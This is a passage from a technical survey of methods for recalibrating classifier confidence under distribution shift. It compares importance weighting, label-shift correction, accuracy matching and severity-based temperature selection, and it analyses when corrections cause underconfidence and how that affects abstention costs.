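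Weakly informative inputs cause a milder version of this problem. At the clinic, an outbreak that raises the share of patients with flu by 10 points raises the share who cough by 6 points. If 55% of patients with flu and 45% of the others coughed, the same outbreak would raise the share who cough by only 1 point. The unlabelled data would still determine the share with flu in principle, but a 1-point error in the measured share who cough would cause a 10-point error in the estimated share with flu.

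## What label-free recalibration methods assume and where they fail

The impossibility proof does not apply to label-free methods because they replace the missing target labels with an assumption about the shift. Most published methods use one of four assumptions.

| Method | Estimated from unlabelled target inputs | Assumption in place of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | How much more common each input has become | Covariate shift, with target inputs that also occur in the source |
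| Label-shift correction | The new class frequencies | Unchanged inputs within each class |
| Accuracy matching | Overall accuracy | Confidence, or agreement between predictions, tracks accuracy |
| Severity matching | The strength of the shift | Shifts with the same mean confidence need the same correction |

A method fails if its assumption is false, but it can also fail when the assumption is true and the estimate is poor.

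### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, labelled source data can stand in for labelled target data if each example counts in proportion to how much more common its input is on the target. Because p(y|x) is the same on both distributions, it cancels, and the average loss on the target is

E_q[loss(X, Y)] = Eₚ[w(X) · loss(X, Y)], where w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

The right side requires labels only from the source. In the earlier example with groups A and B, this weighting turns the source accuracy of 0.80 at score 0.8 into the target accuracy of 0.65.

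In 2020, Pampari and Ermon used this identity for recalibration, as did Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. The procedure has three steps:

1. Mix source and target inputs in equal numbers and train a second classifier, the discriminator, to estimate the probability d(x) that an input came from the source.
2. Give each labelled validation example from the source the weight (1 − d(x)) / d(x).
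3. Choose the T with the lowest weighted loss.

An input that the discriminator assigns to the source with probability 0.2 gets a weight of 4. Using the discriminator avoids estimating the source and target densities, which is very hard for images.

No weight can create labelled examples of something the source doesn't contain, so the target inputs must also occur in the source. Even then, the weights can be so uneven that a few examples decide the result. The effective sample size measures this. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average of about the same precision:

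n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

If all weights are equal, n_eff equals n. If 990 of 1,000 validation examples instead have a weight of 0.1 and the other ten have a weight of 90.1, n_eff is about 12, and those ten examples almost entirely determine T.

The effective sample size, n_eff, falls quickly as the distributions move apart. If the source inputs have a standard normal distribution and the target shifts their mean by δ standard deviations, n_eff is roughly n · exp(−δ²). With 5,000 validation examples, a shift of one standard deviation reduces n_eff to about 1,840, and a shift of two reduces it to about 92. Small shifts in many features add up, so moving 100 independent features by 0.2 standard deviations each also reduces n_eff to about 92.

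Errors in the estimated weights also matter. Park and colleagues prove an upper bound on the target error in which (1 + U)⁴ multiplies the discriminator's error, where U is the largest possible weight. If U is 9, the multiplier is 10,000. The bound is too loose to predict the actual error, but it explains why both groups worried about large weights.

With the true weights, the method works almost as well as fitting on target labels. Pampari and Ermon built two-class problems from CIFAR-10 and changed the class ratio from 1:4 in the source to 4:1 in the target. The ECE was 12.4% with a temperature fitted on source data, 3.0% with a weighted one and 2.7% with one fitted on target labels. Changing the class ratio is label shift, but hardly any of these images are ambiguous between the two classes, so the label probabilities for each image stay the same and the covariate-shift assumption also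 holds.

Estimated weights gave less consistent results. Pampari and Ermon tested them on Office-Home, a set of pictures of 65 kinds of everyday objects in four styles (art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs). Weighting lowered the ECE of temperature scaling in six of the 12 possible source-target pairs and raised it in the other six. With Platt scaling, it helped in 11 pairs and made no difference in one. In a separate test, they added random noise to the true weights, and with enough noise, weighted temperature scaling did worse than no recalibration.

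Park and colleagues' results show a similar range. The table gives the target ECE for three of their pairs. USPS and MNIST contain handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and Webcam and Amazon contain pictures of office objects.

| Source and target | No recalibration | Source-fitted T | Weighted T |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS to MNIST | 42.4% | 36.9% | 7.7% |
| MNIST to SVHN | 60.0% | 10.3% | 25.5% |
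| Webcam to Amazon | 27.5% | 54.6% | 54.2% |

USPS and MNIST are similar enough for weighting to work. But handwritten digits hardly overlap with photographs of house numbers, and Park and colleagues found that most MNIST examples had weights close to zero. The few examples with larger weights determined the temperature, and the result varied widely between runs.

The Webcam failure probably has another cause. All of the calibration error there is overconfidence, so mean confidence was about 97% while accuracy was 42%. This would be expected if the network made almost no mistakes on the 119 validation images, because the fitted temperature would then push every confidence towards 1. Reweighting cannot help in that case, because it doesn't change which predictions are correct.

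To increase the overlap, both groups computed the weights from the network's internal features instead of the raw images. Park and colleagues also trained an extra layer that makes source and target features hard to tell apart. Together, this layer and the weighting reduced ECE to 8.6% on the shift from MNIST to SVHN, although it still varied considerably between runs. But even if the covariate-shift assumption holds for images, it may not hold for features, because two images with the same features can have different label probabilities and a shift can change how often each occurs. The recalibration map has the same problem with scores.

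*Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020) introduces TransCal, which reduces the large weights by raising every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5, a weight of 100 becomes 10, and at λ = 0 the method makes no correction for the shift. TransCal chooses λ and T together to minimise the weighted ECE, with a further correction that makes the estimate less noisy. It isn't clear why the λ that minimises the estimated error should also make the estimate most accurate.

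TransCal did well on a network trained on ImageNet photographs and adapted to black-and-white sketches of the same classes. The adaptation used unlabelled sketches to make the network's features for photographs and sketches more alike. On the sketches, the ECE was 19.7% without recalibration, 14.7% with a source-fitted temperature, 8.1% with TransCal and 4.7% with the oracle temperature. On Office-Home, TransCal had the lowest average error of the label-free methods, but it raised the ECE from 14.5% to 15.6% on the shift from photographs to product pictures.

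The adaptation seems to have been essential. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, tested TransCal on the same photographs and sketches, but with an ordinary ResNet-50 that had not been trained on sketches. The ECE was 52.2% with TransCal and 22.3% without recalibration. They attribute the high error to poor weight estimates caused by the large difference between the two sets of features. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* lists TransCal at 8.10% on the sketches next to results for a ResNet-50. That matches Wang and colleagues' figure for the adapted network, so the comparison probably mixes two networks.

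### Label-shift correction

Under label shift, there is much less to estimate because the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. With K classes, only the K class frequencies are unknown, and they can be estimated from the network's predictions. At the clinic in the earlier example, 80% of patients with flu and 20% of the others cough. If 68% of the target patients cough, the share π with flu must satisfy 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.68, so π is 0.80.

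For more classes this becomes a system of equations. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of source validation examples with prediction i and true class j. Let u list the share of each prediction on the target. The ratios of new to old class frequencies are then

w = C⁻¹u

At the clinic, w is 1.6 for flu and 0.4 for no flu. With these ratios, Bayes' rule corrects the probabilities p₁ to p_K that the network gives for an input:

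corrected pₖ = wₖpₖ / (w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K)

For a coughing patient, this correction raises the probability of flu from 0.80 to 0.94. Unlike temperature scaling, it can also change which class has the highest probability.

Expectation-maximisation (EM) instead estimates the frequencies iteratively. It starts with the source frequencies, applies the correction above to every target prediction, averages the results to get new frequencies, and repeats. At the clinic, the estimated share with flu rises from 0.50 to 0.61, then 0.68, then 0.72, and converges to 0.80.

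The inputs must carry information about the class, and every target class must also occur in the source. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) explicitly states the second requirement. EM also needs good calibration on the source. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) says that EM is sure to find the right class frequencies only if the probabilities of all classes are calibrated, not just the confidence in the top answer. Confusion-matrix methods can work with a poorly calibrated network, but in earlier comparisons EM was more accurate when used with a good calibration map fitted on source data.

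Popordanoska and colleagues use the ratios to estimate the calibration error on the target without labels. They sort predictions into bins by score, and within each bin

estimated frequency of class k = wₖ × (share of source examples in this bin with label k) / (share of target inputs in this bin)

The shares are fractions of all source examples and all target inputs. In the source, 40% of patients have both flu and a cough, so the estimated frequency of flu among coughing patients is 1.6 × 0.40 / 0.68 = 0.94, as before. Comparing these frequencies with the predicted probabilities gives the calibration error. LaSCal, a later method from the same group, recalibrates by choosing the temperature that minimises this estimated error. Because it uses a single temperature, it can find the best T but cannot make the full correction.

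The formula also provides a partial test of the assumption. The estimated frequencies in a bin should add up to one. If the shift is of another kind and there are more bins than classes, they usually won't. The clinic has only two classes and two scores, so the sum is always one and the test can't detect a violation.

When the assumption holds, the correction can be nearly perfect. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* shows this in a simulation where the share of one class rose from 50% to 80%. Estimated ratios are less reliable on harder data. Popordanoska and colleagues compared four ways of estimating the ratios on CIFAR-100. A regularised version of the confusion-matrix method gave the most accurate estimates of calibration error, but using the true ratios was more accurate still. In Afrin and Shihab's label-shift experiment, estimated ratios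 gave only about a third of the improvement that the true ones did.

A false assumption can do more harm than a poor estimate. If a cold caused the extra coughing at the clinic, the uncorrected confidence is 0.80 and accuracy is 62%, so the calibration error is 0.18. A label-shift correction would change the confidence to 0.94 for "flu" predictions and 0.50 for "no flu" predictions. The correct values are 0.59 and 0.69, so the correction would raise the calibration error to 0.30.

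Zhang and colleagues propose a way to estimate class frequencies that doesn't require full calibration. Their method first counts how often each class occurs among the most confident predictions. It then goes through the remaining inputs from most to least confident, corrects each prediction with the current frequencies, and adds the result to the count. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this estimated the frequencies more accurately than EM at every strength of label shift they tested.

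But the method requires an accurate network that gives most of its answers with high confidence. At the clinic, every answer has a confidence of 0.80. The method would count the 68% of patients who cough and report that 68% have flu, when the true share is 80%.

### Matching mean confidence to estimated accuracy

A different approach estimates only the overall accuracy on the target and chooses the T at which mean confidence equals that estimate. Average thresholded confidence, from Garg and colleagues, is a popular way to get the estimate. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source validation examples above it equals the source accuracy. If source accuracy is 84%, then 84% of those examples exceed the threshold. The estimated target accuracy is the share of target inputs above the same threshold.

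This works if the share of inputs above the threshold changes by the same amount as accuracy. That condition can easily fail, as the two-class example with normally distributed inputs shows. In the source distribution, 84% of inputs are more than 0.33 from zero, so the threshold is a distance of 0.33. The table compares the resulting estimate with the true accuracy and the mean confidence at the source-fitted temperature of 2.

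| Distribution | True accuracy | Thresholded estimate | Mean confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Added noise | 69% | 88% | 88% |
| Weaker signal | 69% | 77% | 80% |
| Lower contrast | 84% | 68% | 74% |
| Source inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 | 62% | 34% | 62% |

For the weaker signal, the estimate is slightly better than the uncorrected confidence. Under added noise, the estimate rises while accuracy falls, and under lower contrast, it falls while accuracy stays the same. In the last row, the source-fitted temperature is already exactly right, but the estimate is 34%, which is below chance. No temperature can lower the confidence to 34%, because the higher of two probabilities is never below 50%.

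Another signal is how often pairs of predictions disagree when the same input is perturbed several times. If a network's mistakes are unstable, low disagreement suggests high accuracy. But a network that gives the same wrong answer every time also shows no disagreement, so this signal makes it look accurate.

Bahi combined both signals in a method for graph networks called STAC. It has four steps:

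1. Estimate accuracy from thresholded confidence.
2. Run the network 6 to 10 times with perturbed features and links, and make a second estimate by subtracting the average pairwise disagreement from 1.
3. Take the lower of the two estimates, â.
4. Choose T so that mean confidence on the target equals â.

On simulated graphs with noisy features, where accuracy was 61%, the ECE was 0.203 without recalibration, 0.191 with a source-fitted temperature and 0.100 with STAC. The oracle temperature gave 0.024, so STAC achieved roughly half of the oracle's reduction in ECE.

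It failed on real data. Bahi added noise to the features of five real graphs and measured the following ECEs:

| Graph | Classes | No recalibration | Source-fitted T | STAC | Oracle T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 18 | 0.145 | 0.206 | 0.200 | 0.022 |
| amazon-ratings | 5 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.432 | 0.024 |
| tolokers | 2 | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.168 | 0.015 |
| minesweeper | 2 | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.128 | 0.020 |
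| questions | 2 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.007 |

STAC was worse than no recalibration on all five graphs, and worse than a source-fitted temperature on four. On amazon-ratings, it estimated accuracy at 0.81 when it was actually 0.38. STAC uses the lower of its two estimates, so both must have been at least this far off. ECE is at least the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so setting mean confidence to 0.81 guarantees an ECE of at least 0.43. The measured ECE was 0.432, so the wrong accuracy estimate explains nearly all of it. Before recalibration, the ECE was only 0.085, so mean confidence was within 0.085 of the accuracy.

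Bahi concludes that estimating accuracy without labels is the main obstacle. The oracle results support this, because a single temperature was enough on every graph and only its estimated value was wrong. Bahi suggests that graphs may be especially difficult because each node's prediction also depends on its neighbours, which the shift affects too. The existing estimators were developed mainly for images and text. The tests covered only five graphs with one kind of artificial noise, so they can't show how often accuracy matching fails elsewhere.

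Even a perfect accuracy estimate doesn't ensure calibration, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the mean. On the reversed target in Afrin and Shihab's example, accuracy and the mean score were both 0.50 although every score was off by 0.50, so matching the mean score to accuracy would change nothing.

Matching mean confidence is enough to calibrate the model only when some temperature T calibrates it fully, as in Bahi's theory of uniform shifts. Mean confidence falls steadily as T rises, so only one temperature gives the right mean. If a temperature that fully calibrates the model exists, it must be that one.

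### Reading severity from confidence

The remaining methods use the network's confidence to judge how severe the shift is, without estimating accuracy, then apply a correction prepared in advance for that severity.

The adaptive calibrator ensemble is based on the argument that harder data need a different calibration map. The paper measures difficulty as the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. Wrong answers have a much higher log loss, so this ratio affects which temperature minimises the total log loss.

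To test this, the researchers resampled ImageNet validation images into sets of different difficulty and fitted a map on each. The maps worked best on ordinary test images when the set's difficulty was close to the original's, 0.27, which corresponds to 79% accuracy. So difficulty matters when everything else stays the same, but the two-class example showed that it doesn't determine T on its own.

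The method fits one map on all 25,000 validation images, the easy set, and another on a hard set with ten wrong answers for every right one. The hard set contains all 5,350 images that the network got wrong and 535 that it got right. For temperature scaling, the two maps combine as

1/T = α / T_easy + (1 − α) / T_hard

α = mean confidence on the target / mean confidence on the easy set

If mean confidence stays the same, α is 1 and the map is the one fitted on source data. As mean confidence on the target falls, the hard set gets more weight. The table gives results for a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet.

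| Target | α | No recalibration | Source-fitted T | Adaptive T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.92 | 9.5% | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.64 | 24.6% | 15.8% | 10.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 0.71 | 17.9% | 10.5% | 6.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.68 | 50.9% | 42.6% | 38.1% |

The adaptive temperature was better than the source-fitted one on all four datasets, and it removed about a third of the remaining error on sketches and renditions. With a spline map, the error on sketches fell by more, from 19.6% to 6.9%. On ordinary ImageNet images α was 0.99, so the method barely changed the correction where no change was needed.

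The network's original ECE was almost three times as high on ImageNet-A as on ImageNet-R, but α was nearly the same. The method therefore applied almost the same correction to both, which left an ECE of 38.1% on ImageNet-A.

The method can also correct too much. On corrupted ImageNet images, it reduced the ECE of temperature scaling from 7.7% to 4.3% at the highest severity but raised it from 2.5% to 3.0% at the lowest. It also raised the spline map's ECE at the lowest severity from 1.8% to 3.7%. A drop in mean confidence doesn't always call for a further reduction, because the network may already have lowered its confidence by the right amount.

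Salvador and colleagues replace the two extreme sets with six surrogate sets of labelled validation images, one left clean and five artificially shifted by pixelating the images at different strengths. Their method fits a temperature on each set, then uses the temperature from the set whose mean confidence is closest to the target's. 100 unlabelled target images were enough to choose the set, far fewer than importance weighting needs.

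This method requires two datasets with the same mean confidence to need the same temperature, whatever caused the shift. Pixelation often seems to be a good enough stand-in for other image corruptions. On corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, surrogate matching and a variant that fits one temperature on all six sets together had the lowest average errors at every strength. The results on other shifts were mixed:

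| Method | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | Office-Home, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 8.77% | 22.29% | 13.95% |
| Source-fitted temperature | 4.81% | 16.09% | 13.89% |
| Park and colleagues' weighting | 5.29% | 38.79% | 13.89% |
| TransCal | 12.26% | 52.24% | 11.25% |
| Surrogate matching | 4.44% | 10.71% | 14.32% |

The methods' ranking almost reverses between ImageNet-Sketch and Office-Home. The Office-Home networks, unlike the ImageNet one, had adapted to unlabelled target images during training. This adaptation helps importance weighting by increasing the overlap between source and target features. It may also keep confidence high on target images that the network still gets wrong, which would lead surrogate matching to underestimate the shift.

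The individual results fit this explanation. In four of the 12 Office-Home pairs, surrogate matching had exactly the same ECE as the source-fitted temperature, which suggests that it selected the clean set and detected no shift. One of these pairs was art to clip art, where the ECE was 28.1%.

Any method that judges severity by confidence alone fails when the network is confidently wrong. In the two-class example, added noise raises mean confidence from 84% to 88% while accuracy falls to 69%. The adaptive calibrator ensemble's α would be 1.05. A hard set with ten wrong answers for every right one would push T_hard to infinity, so the formula would give T = 2/1.05, or about 1.9, when the right temperature is 8. The method would slightly raise the network's confidence, although the network is already overconfident by 19 points. Limiting α to 1 would prevent the increase but would still leave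 T at 2.

Real networks can behave in a similar way, as Lehmann and colleagues' encoders did on satellite images completely covered by cloud.

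## How corrections for shift cause underconfidence

A correction for shift can lower confidence too far if the recalibration map is fitted on harder data than the data it is later used on. The model then becomes underconfident and may withhold answers that are nearly always right. Some networks are underconfident even before any correction, as Hekler and colleagues found on ordinary photographs.

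### Fitting on harder data

In the two-class example with normally distributed inputs, the right temperature is 2 on the source data and 8 after noise raises the variance v from 1 to 4. Fitting a single temperature on an equal mixture of source and noisy data gives about 4.8. The table shows the mean confidence at each temperature.

| Test data | Accuracy | T = 2, fitted on source | T = 4.8, fitted on both | T = 8, fitted on noisy data |
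|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 84% | 84% | 71% | 64% |
| Added noise, v = 4 | 69% | 88% | 77% | 69% |

The compromise temperature of 4.8 leaves the model underconfident by 13 points on the source half of the fitting data and overconfident by 8 points on the noisy half. It is exactly right only at a noise variance of about 2.4, so as the noise grows, the ECE falls to zero and then rises again, whereas with T = 2 it rises from the start.

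Using T = 8 on the source data makes confidence about 20 points too low, and using T = 2 on the noisy data makes it about 19 points too high. The ECE is about 0.2 in both cases.

### Adding noise to the validation images

In 2021, Tomani and colleagues proposed fitting recalibration maps on validation images with added random noise. Each image receives noise at one of ten strengths, which are chosen separately for each dataset so that the network's accuracy falls in equal steps down to chance. Accuracy on the whole perturbed set is therefore roughly halfway between accuracy on clean images and chance. The labels stay the same, and any recalibration map can be fitted in the usual way.

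They tested the maps on types of image distortion that were not used in fitting. These were rotations, shifts, zooms and shears for CIFAR-10, and common corruptions such as blur, snow and compression for ImageNet. The table gives the mean ECE over all test conditions for four of their 11 networks.

| Network | No recalibration | Temperature, clean fit | Temperature, noisy fit | Isotonic, clean fit | Isotonic, noisy fit |
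|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 17.6% | 4.9% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 8.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 13.0% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 5.7% | 4.5% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 2.9% |

Noise lowered the mean error in 51 of the 55 combinations of 11 networks and five recalibration maps. The largest exception was temperature scaling for VGG19 on ImageNet, where noise doubled the error, making it higher than with no recalibration. The same architecture had gained the most from noise on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling without noise left an error of 15.8% on CIFAR-10 but only 4.5% on ImageNet, so there was much less overconfidence to correct on ImageNet.

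These averages combine mild and severe damage. When Tomani and colleagues separated the ImageNet results by severity, noise-fitted temperatures left the network about as badly calibrated on undamaged images as it was without recalibration. As the damage increased, calibration error fell with the noise-fitted temperatures but rose with ordinary ones.

Isotonic regression mostly avoided this problem. When fitted on noisy images, it was about as well calibrated on undamaged images as the standard maps were. Tomani and colleagues suggest that a single temperature is not flexible enough to suit every level of damage. Their explanation is plausible if damage usually lowers a network's scores. High scores would then come mostly from undamaged images and low scores from damaged ones, and a flexible map could correct the two ranges differently.

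But flexibility does not always prevent the problem. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* tested the same noise procedure on a ResNet-152 with a spline map, which is also flexible. Of the three versions of ImageNet-V2, V2-C is the mildest shift for this network. The network's mean confidence on V2-C is 99% of its mean confidence on the source data.

| Target | Spline, clean fit | Spline, noisy fit |
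|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2-C | 1.3% | 9.3% |
| ImageNet-V2-A | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 13.1% | 2.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 19.6% | 8.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 45.4% | 32.4% |

Noise greatly reduced the error on sketches and renditions but increased it on the new photographs. Across networks, larger benefits also came with greater harm. For DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, noise lowered the error on sketches by only 5 points, from 20.8% to 15.9%, and raised the error on V2-C by only 1.5 points.

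### Is the added error underconfidence?

These two papers report the added error as ECE, which does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The results by severity, from the same ResNet-152 tested on corrupted ImageNet images, suggest the direction of the error.

| Corruption severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 6.1% | 7.9% | 9.8% | 12.4% | 15.5% |
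| Temperature, clean fit | 2.5% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 5.2% | 7.7% |
| Temperature, noisy fit | 9.3% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

Noise makes the network less accurate, so the noisy fit should give a higher temperature than the clean fit, and a higher temperature lowers every confidence. At severity 1, the clean fit left an ECE of 2.5%, so mean confidence exceeded accuracy by at most 2.5 points. The excess must be smaller under the noisy fit, yet the ECE is 9.3%, so most of that error is almost certainly underconfidence. The fall in error from severity 1 to severity 5 is also consistent with underconfidence, because stronger corruption usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, which gradually offsets the underconfidence.

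This inference is weaker for the spline map, which can raise some confidences while lowering others. The rise in ECE from 1.3% to 9.3% on V2-C probably has the same cause, but the ECE alone isn't enough to establish this.

More direct evidence comes from a method that changes the training instead of the recalibration map. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed fine detail from some of the training images to make the network rely on shapes, which shift affects less than fine texture. Their reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy against confidence, show that stronger filtering left the network underconfident on undamaged source images.

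In one of their results, a network with filtering had an accuracy of 95.2% and an ECE of 11.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images. Arithmetic alone confirms that more than half of this ECE is underconfidence. Confidence never exceeds 1, so in each bin it can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. Over all bins, overconfidence can therefore contribute at most the overall error rate, here 4.8 points. The remaining 6.7 points or more must be underconfidence. The same check reveals some underconfidence in any model whose ECE is larger than its error rate.

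Zhang and colleagues also found a way to reduce the calibration error on clean images. Whenever a training step on the mixed images would worsen calibration on the unfiltered source images, their method removes the part of the step that conflicts. This cut the ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images from 11.5% to 0.7%, and on corrupted ones from 9.8% to 6.8%. On CIFAR-100, it cut the clean error from 11.7% to 2.8% but raised the error on corrupted images from 9.7% to 10.5%. Unlike a single temperature, which rescales all scores by the same factor, a network can adjust its scores separately for filtered and unfiltered images.

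### Adding unrelated images

Roschewitz and colleagues used texture photographs unrelated to the task, whereas noise imitates a particular kind of damage. They added about one texture for every ten labelled validation images and gave each texture a label spread evenly over all K classes. They trained 420 networks across eight tasks, with images ranging from wildlife photographs to mammograms.

For temperature scaling, the effect of these images follows from the derivative that determines T. A texture image with logits z₁ to z_K adds the term

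Σₖ pₖ·zₖ − (1/K) Σₖ zₖ

to dL/dβ, where β is 1/T. The first sum is an average of the logits that gives more weight to the larger ones, so it is never smaller than the plain average in the second. The term is therefore positive unless all the logits are equal, and a positive term pushes β down and T up. Every texture image thus lowers the confidence of the final map, whatever the future shift turns out to be.

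In the two-class example, suppose the textures produce logits as large as the source inputs do. Adding one texture for every ten source inputs then raises the fitted temperature from 2 to about 2.7. Mean confidence on the source falls from 84% to 80%, while accuracy stays at 84%.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that calibration under shift improved on all eight tasks, but calibration on the source worsened on five of them. They report ECE and Brier scores, which don't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. With temperature scaling, however, raising the temperature lowers confidence, so if the ordinary temperature was about right on the source, a higher one would make the model underconfident there.

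The trade was often worthwhile. Among networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models, temperature scaling with textures had the best average calibration across source and shifted data on six of the eight tasks. The best number of textures varied by task, but one texture for every ten validation images was a reasonable compromise for most tasks.

However, when Roschewitz and colleagues built ensembles by averaging the probabilities of three networks, adding textures often made calibration worse under shift, including on retinal photographs, mammograms and tissue slides. It harmed calibration even more on the source data. They recommend fitting an ordinary temperature for each network before averaging.

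Adding textures probably makes an ensemble underconfident because averaging its members' predictions already lowers confidence. Suppose two networks choose class A with confidence 0.9 and a third chooses class B with confidence 0.9. With only two classes, the ensemble's confidence in A is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.63. An ensemble's mean confidence cannot exceed the average of its members' mean confidences, while its accuracy is usually higher than theirs. An ensemble of well-calibrated networks therefore tends to be underconfident on the source data. This gives it some protection against shift, but adding textures lowers its confidence further.

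Fitting the temperature after averaging, rather than before, gave better calibration on the source but worse calibration under shift. That result fits this explanation, because a temperature fitted after averaging removes the ensemble's underconfidence on the source, and with it the protection under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues do not report signed gaps for the ensembles, so the explanation remains untested.

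### Corrections that vary by input

A correction that lowers confidence only on unfamiliar inputs could in principle avoid the cost on the source. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, developed such a method, density-aware calibration. For an input x, it measures the distance s_l to the k-th nearest training example in the feature space of each chosen layer l of the network. The temperature is then

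T(x) = w₀ + Σ_l w_l·s_l

The weights w_l cannot be negative, so a greater distance never lowers the temperature. The method fits them on labelled source images by minimising the squared error of the probabilities. A standard map, such as temperature scaling, then recalibrates the result.

On corrupted images, this worked fairly well. The table gives the mean ECE over clean images and five severities of corruption.

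| Network | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | Density-aware, then temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 34.4% | 11.5% | 6.5% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 23.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 10.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 3.8% | 4.2% | 3.8% |

On clean images, adding the density-aware step to temperature scaling changed the ECE by less than half a point in either direction for the six networks with published differences. Noise-fitted temperatures worsened it much more. But with a different map that preserves the order of the logits, the density-aware step raised DenseNet-121's mean error on CIFAR-100 from 11.0% to 15.0%. Roschewitz and colleagues also found mixed results on natural shifts.

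The method uses distance from the source data to detect a loss of accuracy. In the two-class example, added noise scatters inputs far from the source data, so the method can detect the noise. A weaker signal moves inputs towards the middle, where there are many source examples, so the distances stay small even though the right temperature doubles from 2 to 4.

Energy-based calibration uses the size of the logits instead of distance. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, compute an energy for each input,

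F = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

which is low when at least one logit is large. They fit one normal distribution to the energies of right answers and another to those of wrong answers, counting all answers on unrelated images as wrong. With T₀ for the ordinary temperature, the temperature for an input is

T(x) = T₀ − θ₁·P_right(F) + θ₂·P_wrong(F)

where P_right and P_wrong are the two densities at the input's energy. The parameters θ₁ and θ₂ come from the same labelled source images and unrelated images. An energy typical of right answers lowers the temperature, and one typical of wrong answers raises it.

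Averaged over clean and corrupted images, the energy-based method reduced the ECE of a DenseNet-201 from 9.3% with temperature scaling to 4.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 5.5% to 4.9% on ImageNet. But only this method had access to unrelated images, and that access accounted for its advantage in the tests by Roschewitz and colleagues. Energy can also be misleading when noise makes the logits larger, as in the two-class example, because the noisy inputs then get energies similar to those of correctly classified inputs.

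Kim and Kwon also combined the two per-input methods. Adding the density-aware step to their own method raised the ECE from 6.0% to 7.8% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and from 5.0% to 5.7% on corrupted ImageNet images, but lowered it from 11.9% to 9.0% on CIFAR-100. Two corrections for the same shift may lower confidence twice, as seems to happen in ensembles. The published errors don't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so they can't show whether this happened here.

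### What underconfidence costs when a model can abstain

If a model passes cases below a confidence threshold to a person, underconfidence reduces its coverage. The table shows this for the two-class example with a threshold of 0.8.

| Data | T | Coverage | Accuracy of the answers | Wrong answers per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 2 (right) | 67% | 93% | 45 |
| Source | 8 (too high) | 4% | over 99% | fewer than 1 |
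| Added noise, v = 4 | 2 (too low) | 76% | 74% | 199 |
| Added noise, v = 4 | 8 (right) | 22% | 86% | 30 |

With T = 8, the model withholds almost all its answers on the source data, including those for 63% of all cases, which it would have answered with 93% accuracy at T = 2. On the noisy data, the model answers more cases at T = 2 than it does on the source data, although it is less accurate and about a quarter of its answers are wrong.

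Which mistake is worse depends on what each outcome costs. A threshold of 0.8 makes sense if a wrong answer costs five times as much as passing a case to a person, because the two options then have equal expected costs at a confidence of 0.8. Counting 1 for each case passed on and 5 for each wrong answer gives these costs per 1,000 cases:

| Data | T = 2 | T = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 560 | 962 |
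| Added noise, v = 4 | 1,233 | 931 |

Passing on every case would cost 1,000. The underconfident model costs only slightly less, so it wastes nearly all of the classifier's value. The overconfident model costs more than 1,000, which is worse than having no classifier. At the same threshold, an underconfident model can't do worse than passing on every case, because each answer it gives is right with a probability of more than 0.8. This is a reason to prefer underconfidence when the shift is unknown and mistakes have a high cost. But of these two temperatures, T = 8 has the lower overall cost only if more than 57% of cases are noisy.

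The harm in this example comes from keeping the threshold at 0.8. With two classes, a larger gap between the logits means higher confidence at every temperature, so changing the temperature doesn't change how cases rank by confidence. On the source, a threshold of 0.59 with T = 8 selects the same cases as 0.8 with T = 2. On the noisy data, a threshold of 0.996 with T = 2 selects the same cases as 0.8 with T = 8. Someone with enough labels from the target could undo the harm by resetting the threshold, without changing the temperature.

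A rule that always abstains on the least confident third of cases would avoid the problem without labels, since it uses only the ranking of cases by confidence. It would hold coverage at two thirds, but the accuracy of the remaining answers could still fall under shift.

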